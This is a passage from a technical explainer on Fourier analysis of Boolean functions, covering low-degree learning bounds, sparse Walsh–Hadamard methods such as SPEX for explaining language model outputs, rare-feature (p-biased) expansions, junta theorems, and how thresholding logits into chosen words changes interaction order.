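| 3 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 36,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 46,000 | 60 years |
| 5 | 8.3 × 10^27 | 56,000 | 15 million years |

Each additional order of interaction adds about 10,000 examples and multiplies the running time by a factor that starts in the hundreds of thousands. A much faster method that tolerated noise would solve the noisy parity problem, so a general shortcut is unlikely if we have only random examples.

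### What the 2026 preprints change

The number of examples in the theorem of Eskenazis and Ivanisvili is proportional to

B^(2d) · d² · log(n/δ)/ε^(d+1),

so a better bound on B means fewer examples. Until August 2026 the best bound, by Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, was e^(κ√(d log d)) for some constant κ. It grows faster than any power of d.

In August, *Polynomial growth of complex polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille constants* (Pellegrino and Teixeira, 2026) claimed a bound that is a fixed power of the degree d for a related inequality about polynomials in complex variables. Three preprints then extended the method to on/off variables. In September, *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (Ivanisvili, 2026) obtained a bound of a constant times d^27, and Slote and colleagues reduced the exponent to 2.943. In October, *Polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille Bounds and Hardy–Littlewood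 Inequalities for Finite Local Systems* (Barbosa, Núñez-Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) obtained a bound of d^(5/2) times the cube of a logarithm.

Ivanisvili's argument is the shortest. Let M be the largest possible value of a certain weighted sum of coefficients, over all functions of degree at most d with values between −1 and 1. If we divide the variables at random into two groups, a term of order 12 or more has at least a sixth of its variables in each group with probability above 86%. Fixing the variables in one group leaves a function of the other group that still has values between −1 and 1 and degree at most d, so its weighted sum is at most M. Hypercontractivity, the property of noise averaging behind Friedgut's theorem, lets us combine these smaller functions with little loss. Terms of order 12 or more therefore contribute at most (3/4)M. The lower orders contribute at most a constant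 times d^22, so M is at most that amount plus (3/4)M, and therefore at most four times that amount. Removing the weights adds another factor of d^5.

All of these papers are preprints. The Boolean ones build on Pellegrino and Teixeira's method, so they are not independent confirmations of one another. Slote and colleagues say that they used ChatGPT to check calculations and that they verified the proofs themselves.

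If the results hold, the part of the example count that depends on B falls from about e^(d^1.5) to about e^d, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponents. That matters at high degree, but the factor 1/ε^(d+1) remains, and it is already 10^11 for an error of 0.1 at degree 10. At orders low enough for a person to read, the 2019 bound already gave the log n result, and the new bounds don't change the running times in the table. Barbosa and colleagues' extension to variables with more than two values is more relevant to networks. It counts interaction order as the number of variables involved, and its exponent for three values is about 2.54.

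### Searching by splitting

Queries allow a different search, which Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin devised in 1989 for cryptography. It finds every coefficient above a threshold θ, whatever its order. Take a function of four bits with two terms,

f = 0.6 · x₁x₄ + 0.3 · x₂x₃,

and suppose we want all coefficients of at least 0.2, so that each has a weight of at least 0.04. Start with all 16 subsets and divide them into those that contain x₁ and those that do not. The two halves have weights 0.36 and 0.09, so we keep both. Now divide each half by whether the subsets contain x₂. The subsets with x₁ but not x₂ have weight 0.36, those with x₂ but not x₁ have weight 0.09, and the other two groups have weight zero, so we discard them. After we do the same for x₃ and x₄, only {1, 4} and {2, 3} remain.

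The total weight is at most 1, so at most 1/θ² groups can have weight θ² or more at any stage. This limits how many groups the search has to split, even with a million variables.

This works only if we can measure the weight of a group without listing its members. Suppose we have processed the first k variables and want the total weight of all subsets whose members among those k are exactly the set T. We draw the remaining variables once and the first k variables twice, which gives two inputs that agree after variable k. We multiply the two outputs together, then multiply by the product of the variables in T from each draw. The average over many such pairs estimates the weight. With the later variables fixed, averaging the output times the product of the variables in T over the first k variables leaves only the terms in the group, and the expected product of two independent draws is the square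 of that average. Averaging this square over the later variables gives the group's sum of squared coefficients, by Parseval's identity.

Two random examples almost never agree on hundreds of variables, so this method needs queries. The number of queries is polynomial in n and 1/θ, but still large. With θ = 0.1 and 1,000 variables, this simplest form of the method needs about 12 million queries per variable to estimate all the weights accurately enough, or about 12 billion in total.

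Eyal Kushilevitz and Mansour turned the search into a learning method in 1993. Let L be the sum of the absolute values of a function's coefficients. The squares of the coefficients with absolute value below ε/L sum to at most (ε/L) · L = ε, so a search with threshold ε/L finds enough coefficients to approximate the function with a mean squared error of about ε. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) states the result in this form, with a running time polynomial in L.

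For example, in a decision tree with ±1 outputs, a leaf at depth k contributes a product of k factors of the form (1 ± xᵢ)/2, which expands into 2^k terms of size 1/2^k. Each leaf therefore adds at most 1 to L, so a tree with 100 leaves has L at most 100, however many variables it reads. When L is 100, the threshold θ for an error of 0.1 is 0.001. The number of queries grows like 1/θ⁴, so this threshold takes about 100 million times as many queries as a threshold of 0.1.

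### Adding up coefficients in bins

The sparse Walsh–Hadamard transform makes many of these measurements at once, assuming that a few large terms account for most of the function. (The ordinary Walsh–Hadamard transform computes all of a function's Fourier coefficients from its table of values.)

Take the same function of four bits. Instead of setting the bits independently, use two switches, u and v, each +1 or −1, and set

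x₁ = u, x₂ = v, x₃ = uv, x₄ = v.

Then x₁x₄ becomes uv and x₂x₃ becomes v · uv = u, so the function becomes 0.6uv + 0.3u. Querying it at all four settings of u and v gives 0.9, −0.3, −0.9 and 0.3, and the usual averages of these outputs give the coefficients of 1, u, v and uv. Each of these coefficients is a bin, the sum of the coefficients of four of the original subsets.

We can find which subset is responsible for a total by repeating the four queries with x₁ flipped each time. A term changes sign if it contains x₁ and stays the same otherwise. Repeating the queries with x₂ flipped instead tests for x₂ in the same way.

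| Bin | Subsets in the bin | Total | With x₁ flipped | With x₂ flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { }, {2,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | {1}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {1,2,4} | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| v | {2}, {4}, {1,3}, {1,2,3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| uv | {3}, {1,2}, {1,4}, {2,3,4} | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The term in bin uv contains x₁ but not x₂, and {1, 4} is the only such subset in the bin. The term in bin u contains x₂ but not x₁, which leaves {2, 3}. This took 12 queries, while the full table has 16 rows.

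Two large terms can fall into the same bin. If the second term were 0.3 · x₁x₂, both would be in bin uv, and the totals would be 0.9, then −0.9, then 0.3. The total from a single term could change sign but not size, so the drop to 0.3 shows that the bin holds more than one term. We can repeat the procedure with a different way of tying the variables to the switches, which will probably separate the two terms. Once we identify a term in one arrangement, we can subtract it from its bins in the others, which often leaves another term alone in its bin.

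SPEX, which Kang, Butler and colleagues built for explaining the outputs of language models, follows this scheme with 8 switches, and so 256 bins, in each of 3 random arrangements. Flipping the variables one at a time would take n rounds of queries, so Kang and colleagues flip groups of variables instead. The sign of a term then shows whether it contains an odd number of variables from the group. They choose the groups using a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, so that every set of up to t variables produces a different pattern of signs. A known decoding algorithm then computes the set from the pattern, without trying candidate sets. About t · log₂ n groups are enough. With t = 5 and n = 1,000, that is 50 signs. Telling apart the roughly 8 × 10^12 sets of five variables takes at least 43.

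The total number of queries is about

3 · 2^8 · 5 · log₂ n,

which is about 38,000 for 1,000 features and about 77,000 for a million. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the number of queries. The computing time is at most about s · d · n steps, up to logarithmic factors, for s large terms of order at most d. With 500 terms, order 5 and a million features, that is a few billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The queries are the expensive part, since each one is a run of the model. We can fix them all in advance and run them in parallel.

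This arithmetic holds only if the number of large terms does not grow with the number of features. We can decode a term only once it is alone in some bin, and each bin yields at most one term this way, so 3 × 256 = 768 bins can yield at most 768 terms. With one large term per feature, a million features would need about 2^19 bins in each arrangement, which would raise the number of queries to about 157 million. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on inputs with up to about 1,000 features, so the figure for a million is an extrapolation. They also report that the 2014 algorithm they started from failed on every problem they tried until they modified it, and they have not yet analysed their version theoretically.

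### What breaks recovery

The large terms are easy to find only if the small ones interfere little. Suppose a function has variance 1 and half of it comes from a huge number of tiny terms. These spread evenly over the 256 bins, and in each bin they add up to a random total of about √(0.5/256) = 0.044. A term with a coefficient of 0.1 gives the right sign in about 99% of the flips. A term of 0.04 gives the wrong sign in about 18% of them, or 9 of the 50 signs, which is more than the code can correct. To halve the interference, we need four times as many bins. Even if we recover all the large terms perfectly, the list has an R² of only 0.5.

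Random measurement noise is less of a problem, because every method here relies on averages. In SPEX, each bin total averages 256 outputs, which shrinks independent errors by a factor of 16. The published log n result assumes exact outputs, as *Subspace Uncertainty and Sharp Sampling Thresholds on the Boolean Cube* (2026) notes, although averaging over more examples would handle bounded, independent errors. Errors that depend on the input are harder to handle. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* credits Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio with a method for functions that no low-degree polynomial fits well. The method chooses the polynomial with the smallest average absolute error, but it also has to consider all the low-order terms.

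Both query methods also require the experimenter to set inputs freely. Goldreich and Levin's search needs pairs of inputs that agree on a chosen set of variables, and the sparse transform needs variables tied together in arbitrary patterns, some of which never occur in real text. With recorded text alone, correlations between the variables distort the estimates. If x₁ and x₂ agree 90% of the time and the output is x₁, then averaging the output times x₂ gives 0.8, so the low-degree algorithm would estimate a large main effect for x₂ even though the function does not depend on it.

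Finally, a function may have no large terms. For example, the address function with 10 address bits and a ±1 output has about a million terms, each with a coefficient of magnitude about 0.001. A search for coefficients above 0.01 returns an empty list, and more queries at that threshold do not help. Lowering the threshold to 0.0005 would find the terms, but the list would be too long to read. The address function is easy to compute, so a failed search for large coefficients does not show that a function is complicated.

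We can detect most of these failures by testing the list on new inputs. Kang and colleagues compare their list's predictions with the model's outputs on 10,000 new random masks and compute R². A low R² shows that the list has missed a large part of the function, but not whether the missing weight lies in a few high-order terms or in many small ones.

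## What changes when features are rarely active?

The search methods in the last section set each variable by a fair coin flip, but a learned feature is off on most inputs. If 100 of a dictionary's million features are on for a typical input, the average feature is on with probability 0.0001, not 1/2. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (Banakh and Michno, 2026) raises the same objection about computational problems, noting that uniformly random inputs hardly ever have far more variables off than on.

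The simplest correction is the p-biased measure, under which each variable is on independently with probability p.

### The p-biased expansion

Let b be 1 if a feature is on and 0 if it is off. The basic variable is now

φ = (b − p)/√(p(1 − p)),

which has mean 0 and variance 1. At p = 1/2 this is the ±1 coding used so far. At p = 0.01 it equals about 9.95 when the feature is on and −0.10 when it is off. Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, use products of these variables as the terms of the expansion, following Michel Talagrand. Different products are still uncorrelated, so each function has exactly one expansion, f̂(S) is the average of f times the product for S, and Parseval's identity holds.

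Keevash, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *Hypercontractivity for global functions and sharp thresholds*, define the joint effect of a set B by the alternating sum that gives its AND coefficient, but with the other features at any setting instead of all off. For a single feature, it is the output with the feature on minus the output with it off. The coefficient of B is then

f̂(B) = [p(1 − p)]^(|B|/2) · E[joint effect of B],

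where the average is over the settings of the other features. To check this for one feature, note that φ is √((1 − p)/p) with probability p and −√(p/(1 − p)) otherwise. Averaging f · φ therefore gives √(p(1 − p)) times the output with the feature on minus the output with it off. Repeating the step for each feature in B gives the formula.

The variance due to B is the square of its coefficient. When features are rare, each extra member of B multiplies [p(1 − p)]^|B| by roughly p, so a high-order term accounts for much variance only if its joint effect is large.

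### The same interaction in different functions

For the AND of two features, b₁b₂, each feature has an average effect of p, because it matters only when the other is on. The two main effects together contribute 2p³(1 − p) to the variance, and the pair contributes p²(1 − p)². The pair's share is therefore

(1 − p)/(1 + p),

which is one third for fair coins and 98% at p = 0.01.

In b₁ + b₂ + b₁b₂, the pair has the same joint effect, 1, and contributes the same variance as before. But each feature now has an average effect of 1 + p, so the main effects contribute far more variance, 2p(1 − p)(1 + p)². The table gives the share of variance at order 2 for both functions and for XOR, which is b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ with a 0/1 output.

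| p | AND | b₁ + b₂ + b₁b₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 3.6% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 0.2% |

At p = 0.01, exactly one of the two features is on in about 2% of inputs, and both are on in 0.01%. AND changes only when both are on, so almost all its variance comes from the pair. XOR and b₁ + b₂ + b₁b₂ already change when one feature comes on, which happens about 200 times as often, so main effects explain nearly all their variance. They explain 98% of XOR's variance, although XOR is the standard example of a pure interaction. The interaction in b₁ + b₂ + b₁b₂ is negligible on average, but it supplies a third of the output when both features are on.

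A function can be far from additive even when each pair's interaction contributes only a small share of the variance, because there are so many pairs. Suppose each of a million features has an AND coefficient of +c or −c at random, and so does each of the 5 × 10^11 pairs. At p = 0.0001, the main effects contribute about 100c² to the variance and the pairs contribute about 5,000c², which is 98% of the total.

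Averaging a variable's influence over all p from 0 to 1 avoids having to choose p, but it hides the difference between AND and OR when features are rarely active. Banakh and Michno cite Guillermo Owen's result that this average equals the Shapley value, a measure of a variable's importance that comes from the study of voting. Each of two features has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both their AND and their OR, but at p = 0.01 its influence is 0.01 in the AND and 0.99 in the OR.

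### Why the junta theorem loses its force

Under fair coins, a function with on/off output and low total influence is nearly a junta. Rare features need a different measure of influence, because flipping a feature that is usually off produces an unusual input. *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (Hatami, 2010) defines a variable's influence as the probability that the output changes when that variable is redrawn from its own distribution.

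His example is the OR of n features with p = 1/n, whose total influence is about 0.74 however large n is. Any k features chosen in advance, with k much smaller than n, are almost always all off, but the output is on about 63% of the time because of the others. Any function of those k features is therefore wrong on at least about 37% of inputs.

Another example is a random graph on 1,000 points. The variables are its 499,500 possible edges, each present with probability 0.0016, and the output is on if the graph contains a triangle. This happens about half the time, and the total influence is about 2. Any 1,000 possible edges chosen in advance include fewer than two actual edges on average, so checking them gives almost no help in predicting the output. Yet whenever the output is on, three edges are enough to prove it.

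When features are rare, the proof of the junta theorem breaks down at the hypercontractive inequality. Keevash and colleagues consider the function that copies one rare feature. For the inequality to hold, noise must multiply each term by about p^(1/4) for every variable in it. That factor is 0.1 at p = 0.0001, compared with 0.58 for fair coins. The resulting bounds grow as p falls. For a function with little weight above order k, Kindler and Safra's theorem gives an approximation whose number of variables is proportional to 1/p^k. For k = 2 and p = 0.0001, that is 10^8, a hundred times the size of the dictionary.

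A low-order function also no longer has to depend on only a few variables. Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2017), in *Low degree almost Boolean functions are sparse juntas*, give the example of a sum of ε/p variables. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.0001, the sum has 1,000 features and equals 0 or 1 on 99.5% of inputs. It is almost an on/off function of degree 1, but no small set of features approximates it well. Dinur and colleagues proved that every nearly on/off function of low degree has a similar form, in which only a few terms are nonzero on a typical input.

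### What replaces the junta

By the Margulis–Russo formula, the total influence of a monotone function is 2p(1 − p) times the rate at which the probability of "on" rises with p. Low influence at small p therefore means that the output becomes likely gradually as p grows, not at a sharp threshold. Much of the theory comes from the study of thresholds.

In 1999 Friedgut showed that if a property of random graphs appears gradually, small subgraphs such as triangles largely determine it. His proof relies on symmetry, meaning that relabelling the points of a graph does not change its properties. A network's features have no such symmetry. In an appendix to Friedgut's paper, Jean Bourgain proved a weaker result that does not need it. If a monotone function has low total influence, switching on some small set of variables raises the probability that the function is on by at least a fixed amount.

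Hatami described the whole function without assuming symmetry or monotonicity. He attaches a test to each of various sets of variables, and each test depends only on the variables in its set. On any input, the output may depend only on the variables in the sets whose tests pass. If there are at most k such variables on average, the function is a k-pseudo-junta. For the OR with p = 1/n, we can give each feature a test that passes when the feature is on, so k = 1. Hatami proved that a function with total influence I is within ε of a k-pseudo-junta, with k at most e^(10^10 · ⌈I⌉²/ε²), where ⌈I⌉ is I rounded up.

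The theorem is not useful in practice for a dictionary in which 100 features are on at a time. With the same tests, every function of the dictionary's features is a 100-pseudo-junta, regardless of its influence, whereas the theorem's bound on k is e^(10^12) for I = 1 and ε = 0.1.

Hatami also showed that for a monotone function with low influence, switching on a bounded number of variables makes the output almost certain to be on. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) extended this to graded variables by encoding each one as many rare bits. Each bit has a level, and the variable's value is the highest level among the bits that are on. A feature then has strength at least t when any of its bits at level t or higher is on, so this condition is an OR of rare bits.

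An OR of small ANDs best describes the triangle example. Friedgut conjectured in 1999 that every monotone function whose probability of being true rises gradually with p is close to such an OR, and *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation* proves it. For p up to 1/2, each AND needs at most e^(C(I+1)²/ε²) variables, where C is a constant.

The proof starts from Hatami's pseudo-junta, which need not be monotone. For each variable in turn, it finds the pairs of inputs where switching the variable on turns the output off, and randomly sets both outputs to "on", with probability 1 − p, or "off", with probability p. This makes the function monotone without raising its expected error. On any input where the repaired function is on, the active features among those that the tests picked out form an AND that guarantees the output. The last step discards the long ANDs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6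 Sol suggested the random choice, and the result has a Lean formalisation. But the theorem does not limit the number of ANDs, which is 166 million for the triangle function, or the time needed to find them.

Keller and Lifshitz (2018), in *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*, do limit the number of ANDs needed, but in a different setting, where the inputs are fair coins and the output is rarely on. If the output is on with probability μ, its total influence (here, the average number of inputs whose flip changes the output) is at least 2μ log₂(1/μ), which a single AND attains. If the influence exceeds this minimum by at most 2μM, some OR of 2^(2^(O(M/ε))) ANDs is wrong on at most a fraction εμ of input settings, and the double exponential is unavoidable. The error has to be relative to μ because a function that is always off is wrong on only a fraction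 μ.

Keevash and colleagues instead proved a hypercontractive inequality for functions in which no set of variables has a large joint effect, measured by its average square. For these functions, the inequality holds with noise that multiplies each term by 1/5 per variable, however small p is. (*Sharp Hypercontractivity for Global Functions* (2023) notes that 1/5 is not the best possible constant.) Checking single variables isn't enough. In the sum of 10,000 ANDs of separate pairs at p = 0.01, a single feature's squared effect is about 0.5% of the sum's average square, but a pair's is about 50%. For monotone functions, the inequality improves Bourgain's theorem. If the total influence is at most a constant times K, switching on some set of O(K) variables raises the probability of "on" by at least e^(−O(K)), compared with Bourgain's e^(−O(K²)).

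These results suggest that for rare features we should list small conjunctions that turn the output on, instead of listing important variables. Such conjunctions are easy to find one at a time if the function is monotone. We start from a real input that has 100 active features and turns the output on. We then switch the features off one by one, restoring any whose removal turns the output off. After 100 queries, the remaining features form a conjunction that is sufficient to turn the output on and has no unnecessary members. This procedure only removes features, so it stays closer to ordinary activations than switching on half the dictionary would.

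Monotonicity is a strong assumption. Hatami's counterexample without it is the parity of n features, each active with probability p = 1/n. Its total influence is at most 2, but fixing a small set of features never makes either output nearly certain. In a language model, a feature such as negation can reverse another feature's effect, so an accurate list would also need conjunctions that require some features to be off.

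### Correlated features

The expansion also works when features have different values of p, or take more values than on and off. In 1948, Wassily Hoeffding showed that a function of independent inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of parts, one for each subset of the variables, such that each part averages to zero over any one of its own variables. The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the function. Statisticians call this decomposition functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Hatami uses it to extend his theorem beyond on/off variables.

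When features are not independent, the parts become correlated, and rarity makes the problem worse. Suppose two features are each on in 1% of inputs, each is on in half the inputs where the other is on, and the output copies feature 1. Feature 1's main effect should have a coefficient of 0.1, and the pair should have a coefficient of zero. But averaging the output times φ₁φ₂ over these inputs gives 0.49 for the pair, about five times the main effect, even though the function has no interaction.

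Functional ANOVA for dependent inputs avoids this by requiring only that each part be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own variables. Parts for different pairs, or for different single features, may be correlated with one another. For two features, the method first fits the best additive formula, and the remainder is the interaction. In the example above, it correctly assigns the whole output to feature 1.

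The interaction's share of the variance of AND depends on how often the two features occur together, even though the function stays the same. When each feature is active with probability 0.01, the share is 98% if the features are independent, 33% if each is active in half the inputs where the other is, and zero if they always occur together.

The main effects also no longer have separate shares of the variance. In the middle case, about a third of the additive formula's variance comes from the covariance between the two features, and there is no neutral way to divide it, because whichever feature we fit first gets credit for everything they share.

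Computing the decomposition for many features requires fitting overlapping terms jointly. With a million features, the main effects alone involve a table of 10^12 correlations, about half of which are duplicates. Interactions are also hard to measure because two independent features with p = 0.0001 are on together only once in 100 million inputs. The pairs that occur together often enough in recorded text are therefore mostly the correlated ones, whose terms overlap the most. If two features never occur together in recorded text, an experimenter has to switch both on artificially to measure their interaction.

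## What happens to interaction order when a score becomes a decision?

A language model scores every possible next word, but the user sees only the word it picks. This last step can greatly change the interaction order. For example, the average of n bits has order 1, but its sign, the majority, has order n. How much this matters depends on the weight at each order. The inputs are again fair coin flips, except where stated.

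### The spectrum of majority

Noise shrinks the weight at order k by a factor of ρ^k, where ρ is 1 minus twice the flip probability. If we write noise stability as a series in ρ, the number in front of ρ^k is therefore the weight at order k. For a large number of voters, the vote total before noise and the total after noise behave like two normal variables with correlation ρ. Such variables have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so the noise stability of majority approaches

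1 − 2 · arccos(ρ)/π = (2/π) · arcsin ρ = (2/π) · (ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …).

Main effects therefore keep 2/π of the weight, or 64%, however large n is. Order 3 has 11%, order 5 has 5%, and the even orders have none. The total weight above order k falls slowly, as about 0.51/√k. To reach an R² of 95%, an interaction list has to include terms up to about order 100, and to reach 99% it has to go up to about order 2,600.

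All of these terms come from inputs near the cutoff. For any set S that contains variable i, we can pair up the inputs that differ only in xᵢ. If both inputs in a pair give the same output, their contributions to f̂(S) cancel, because x^S has opposite signs on them. This leaves only the pairs where flipping xᵢ changes the majority, which happens when the other n − 1 votes are tied. The product of those n − 1 votes has the same sign on every tie, so the coefficient on all n variables is exactly as large as a main effect. With 101 voters, both are about 0.08.

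Main effects explain less of a decision's variance as the cutoff moves away from the middle of the score's distribution. Suppose a score is the sum of many small, equal main effects, and the decision is "yes" only when the score is at least two standard deviations above its mean, which happens on about 2.3% of inputs. Main effects then explain 13% of the decision's variance, and pairwise interactions explain 26%.

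Some theorems limit how many inputs can lie near a cutoff. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2018) uses one for additive scores. If no weight exceeds τ standard deviations of the score, the score lands in any given interval of length ℓ standard deviations on at most a fraction ℓ + 2τ of inputs. *Optimal bound for the polynomial Littlewood-Offord problem* (Grebennikov, 2026) proves a bound for scores that contain products. If a score of degree d has r order-d terms that share no variables and have coefficients of at least γ, it is within γ of a cutoff with probability at most C · 2^d · √d/√r, where C is an unspecified constant. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro found the proof, and Grebennikov verified and rewrote it.

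### Chow's theorem

The high-order terms of majority contain no information beyond its main effects, because majority is a linear threshold function, meaning the sign of an additive score. In 1961 C. K. Chow proved that the average and the main effects of such a function determine it completely.

To prove this, let f be the sign of an additive score L that is never exactly zero, and let g be any function with ±1 outputs that has the same average and main effects as f. Since L is a weighted sum of a constant and single variables, E[f · L] and E[g · L] depend only on the average and main effects that f and g share, so they are equal. But f · L is |L| on every input, and g · L is −|L| wherever g differs from f. If g differed from f on any input, E[g · L] would be smaller than E[f · L], so g must equal f.

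The argument also works for polynomials. If a decision is the sign of a score of degree k, the decision's coefficients up to order k determine it. The same argument shows that thresholding a score of degree less than n cannot produce the parity of n bits. Parity is uncorrelated with every product of fewer than n of the bits, so if it were the sign of such a score L, the average of |L| would be zero, which is impossible because L would be nonzero on every input. A model that computes the parity of 20 features by thresholding a score must therefore have a term of order 20 in that score.

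R² understates how much a list of main effects tells us about a threshold function. The main effects of majority have an R² of only 64%, but if we add them up and take the sign, we get majority exactly. Other threshold functions are harder to recover, because Chow's theorem guarantees that the function is unique but gives no formula for the weights. Diakonikolas and Servedio note that some threshold functions on n bits need whole-number weights as large as 2^(Ω(n log n)). They also show that much smaller weights are enough if we accept errors on a fraction ε of inputs. Chow's theorem also assumes exact coefficients, and measured ones have errors.

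### Noise sensitivity

The noise sensitivity of an on/off function is the probability that its output changes when each input flips independently with a small probability. Yuval Peres proved that the noise sensitivity of a linear threshold function is at most a constant times the square root of the flip probability, however many inputs there are.

This follows from a bound on total influence. In a linear threshold function, each variable's influence equals the absolute value of its main effect. The squares of the n main effects add up to at most 1, so their absolute values add up to at most √n. If each variable flips with probability 1/m, we can produce this noise by assigning the variables to m blocks at random and flipping every variable in one block. The function is then a linear threshold function of m switches, each of which flips one block. Its total influence is at most √m, so flipping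 one switch at random changes the output with probability at most √m/m = 1/√m. For example, if each input flips with probability 1%, the decision changes with probability at most 10%.

Noise nearly erases terms of order m or more at this flip rate, so the bound also limits their total weight to about 2.3/√m. Any decision made by comparing an additive score with a cutoff therefore has at least 95% of its weight below order 2,140, even with a million features. The bound from total influence alone would give order 20,000. Interactions of either order are too large for a person to read, but the limit can still show that a decision doesn't come from an additive score. If we measure 80% of a decision's weight at order 10 or more, an additive score can't have produced it, because the limit there is 73%.

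The same proof covers rare features if they are independent. We draw two values for each feature from its own distribution, and let each switch choose which of the two values its block uses. The decision is again a linear threshold of the switches, so redrawing each feature with probability 1/m changes the decision with probability at most 1/√m, for any p. At least 95% of the weight lies below about order 4,000.

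### Thresholds of polynomial scores

If the score contains interactions of order up to d, each product of d variables becomes a product of at most d switches, so the block argument still works once we have a bound on total influence. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) proves that a total influence bound of O(d√n) for all thresholds of such scores is equivalent to a noise sensitivity bound of O(d√ε) at flip probability ε.

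Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial conjectured in 1994 which threshold of a degree-d polynomial has the largest total influence. Their candidate, as *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states it, depends only on the sum of the variables and alternates in sign across the d + 1 possible sums closest to zero. It has d cutoffs near the middle, compared with one for majority, so its total influence is roughly d times as large for fixed d.

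The first general bounds were far from this. Harsha, Klivans and Meka (2009), in *Bounding the Sensitivity of Polynomial Threshold Functions*, proved a total influence of about n^(1−1/(4d+6)) and a matching noise sensitivity of about ε^(1/(4d+6)). At degree 2 and a flip probability of 1%, the latter is 0.72 before constants, which says almost nothing about an on/off output. Kane (2012), in *The Correct Exponent for the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture*, brought the total influence down to

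√n · (log n)^(O(d log d)) · 2^(O(d² log d)),

which has the right power of n for every fixed d.

The exact form of the conjecture is false. Kim, Maldonado and Wellens gave counterexamples at degree 2 in *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d = 2* (2017), and Brynmor Chapman published another disproof in 2018. The version that replaces the exact maximum with O(d√n) was still open in January 2026. Kothari, Kovacs-Deak, Wang and Yang proposed a weaker conjecture in *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), about the function that is on wherever a polynomial of degree d is nonzero.

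Grebennikov's paper proves the weaker conjecture. It does so by bounding the total influence of any function f = p/q, where p and q have degree at most d and q is never zero. Consider what multiplication by f does to polynomials of degree at most k, and in particular how much it sends to orders above k. If a polynomial is q times something of degree at most k − d, multiplying by f turns it into p times the same thing, which still has degree at most k. So the part that moves above order k has few dimensions, at most the number of subsets with between k − d + 1 and k members. A matrix with few dimensions and bounded stretching has a small sum of squared entries, and here the entries are Fourier coefficients of f. Adding up over all k gives, for large n, a total influence of at most about 2.5 · d√n · M², where M is the largest absolute value of f. (The total influence here is Σ |S| · f̂(S)².)

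Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released a proof of the O(d√n) conjecture itself, according to an update to Grebennikov's paper dated 7 October 2026. Grebennikov describes its ideas as roughly similar to those in his paper, with several additions. He does not say that he checked the proof, so Kane's bound is safer to rely on for now.

In 2026, Banakh and Michno extended low-degree concentration for polynomial thresholds to p-biased inputs. They bounded noise sensitivity using random restrictions, which fix some variables at random, and polynomials in which no variable dominates. None of these results covers correlated features.

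### Logits, probabilities and chosen words

A language model converts its logits into probabilities and then picks a word. Suppose only two words are plausible, and the first word's logit minus the second's is −4 + 3a + 3b, where a and b each equal 1 if their feature is on and 0 if it is off. The last row of the table gives the AND coefficient for the two features.

| Features on | Logit difference | Probability of first word | Log of that probability | First word has higher score |
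|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0 |
| One | −1 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | +0.36 | −1.52 | +1 |

The features do not interact in the logits. Their interaction is positive in the probability and negative in the log-probability, the quantity language models are usually trained on. The decision is an AND of the features. If the constant were −1 instead of −4, the decision would be an OR, and the interaction in the probability would be −0.50.

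To sample one of two words, a program can draw a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and pick the first word if its probability exceeds u. This is the same as picking the first word if the logit difference exceeds a random cutoff. For a fixed u, the choice is a sharp threshold function of the logit difference, and the first word's probability is the average of these functions over all values of u.

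Averaging over the random cutoff suppresses high orders, as noise does. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of many small, equal main effects, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The logistic function that turns this difference into a probability is within 0.01 of a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation 1.7, so the random cutoff acts like extra normal noise. The weight of majority at order k is then multiplied by r^k, where r = s²/(s² + 1.7²).

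| Output | Order 1 | Order 3 | Above order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability, s = 1.7 | 95% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Probability, s = 5.1 | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Probability, s = 17 | 69% | 11% | 19% |
| Higher-scoring word | 64% | 11% | 26% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 multiplies every logit difference by ten, which would take a model from the second row to the fourth.

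When more than two words are plausible, the model picks a word only if it scores higher than each of the others, so the decision is an AND of several thresholds. The noise bound still applies to each comparison, so with three competing words to beat, the chance that noise changes the decision is at most three times the bound for a single comparison.

Each chosen word then becomes part of the input for the next choice. In an idealised case, suppose every decision is a majority of many earlier decisions, and no decision is used twice. A main effect on the final output can then arise only through main effects at every step, so the share of the weight on main effects falls from 64% after one step to 26% after three and 1% after ten. An answer of hundreds of words could therefore depend on high-order interactions among features of the prompt even if every logit were additive. Real words do not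 depend on earlier ones this neatly, and many choices are nearly certain, so small changes have little effect on them.

Activation functions inside the network act as softer thresholds. The ReLU, a common one, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If its input is a sum of many small, equal main effects with mean zero, 73% of the output's variance is at order 1, 23% is at order 2 and 3% is at higher orders. With a sharp threshold at the same point, 36% of the variance is above order 2.

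### Which scale to list on

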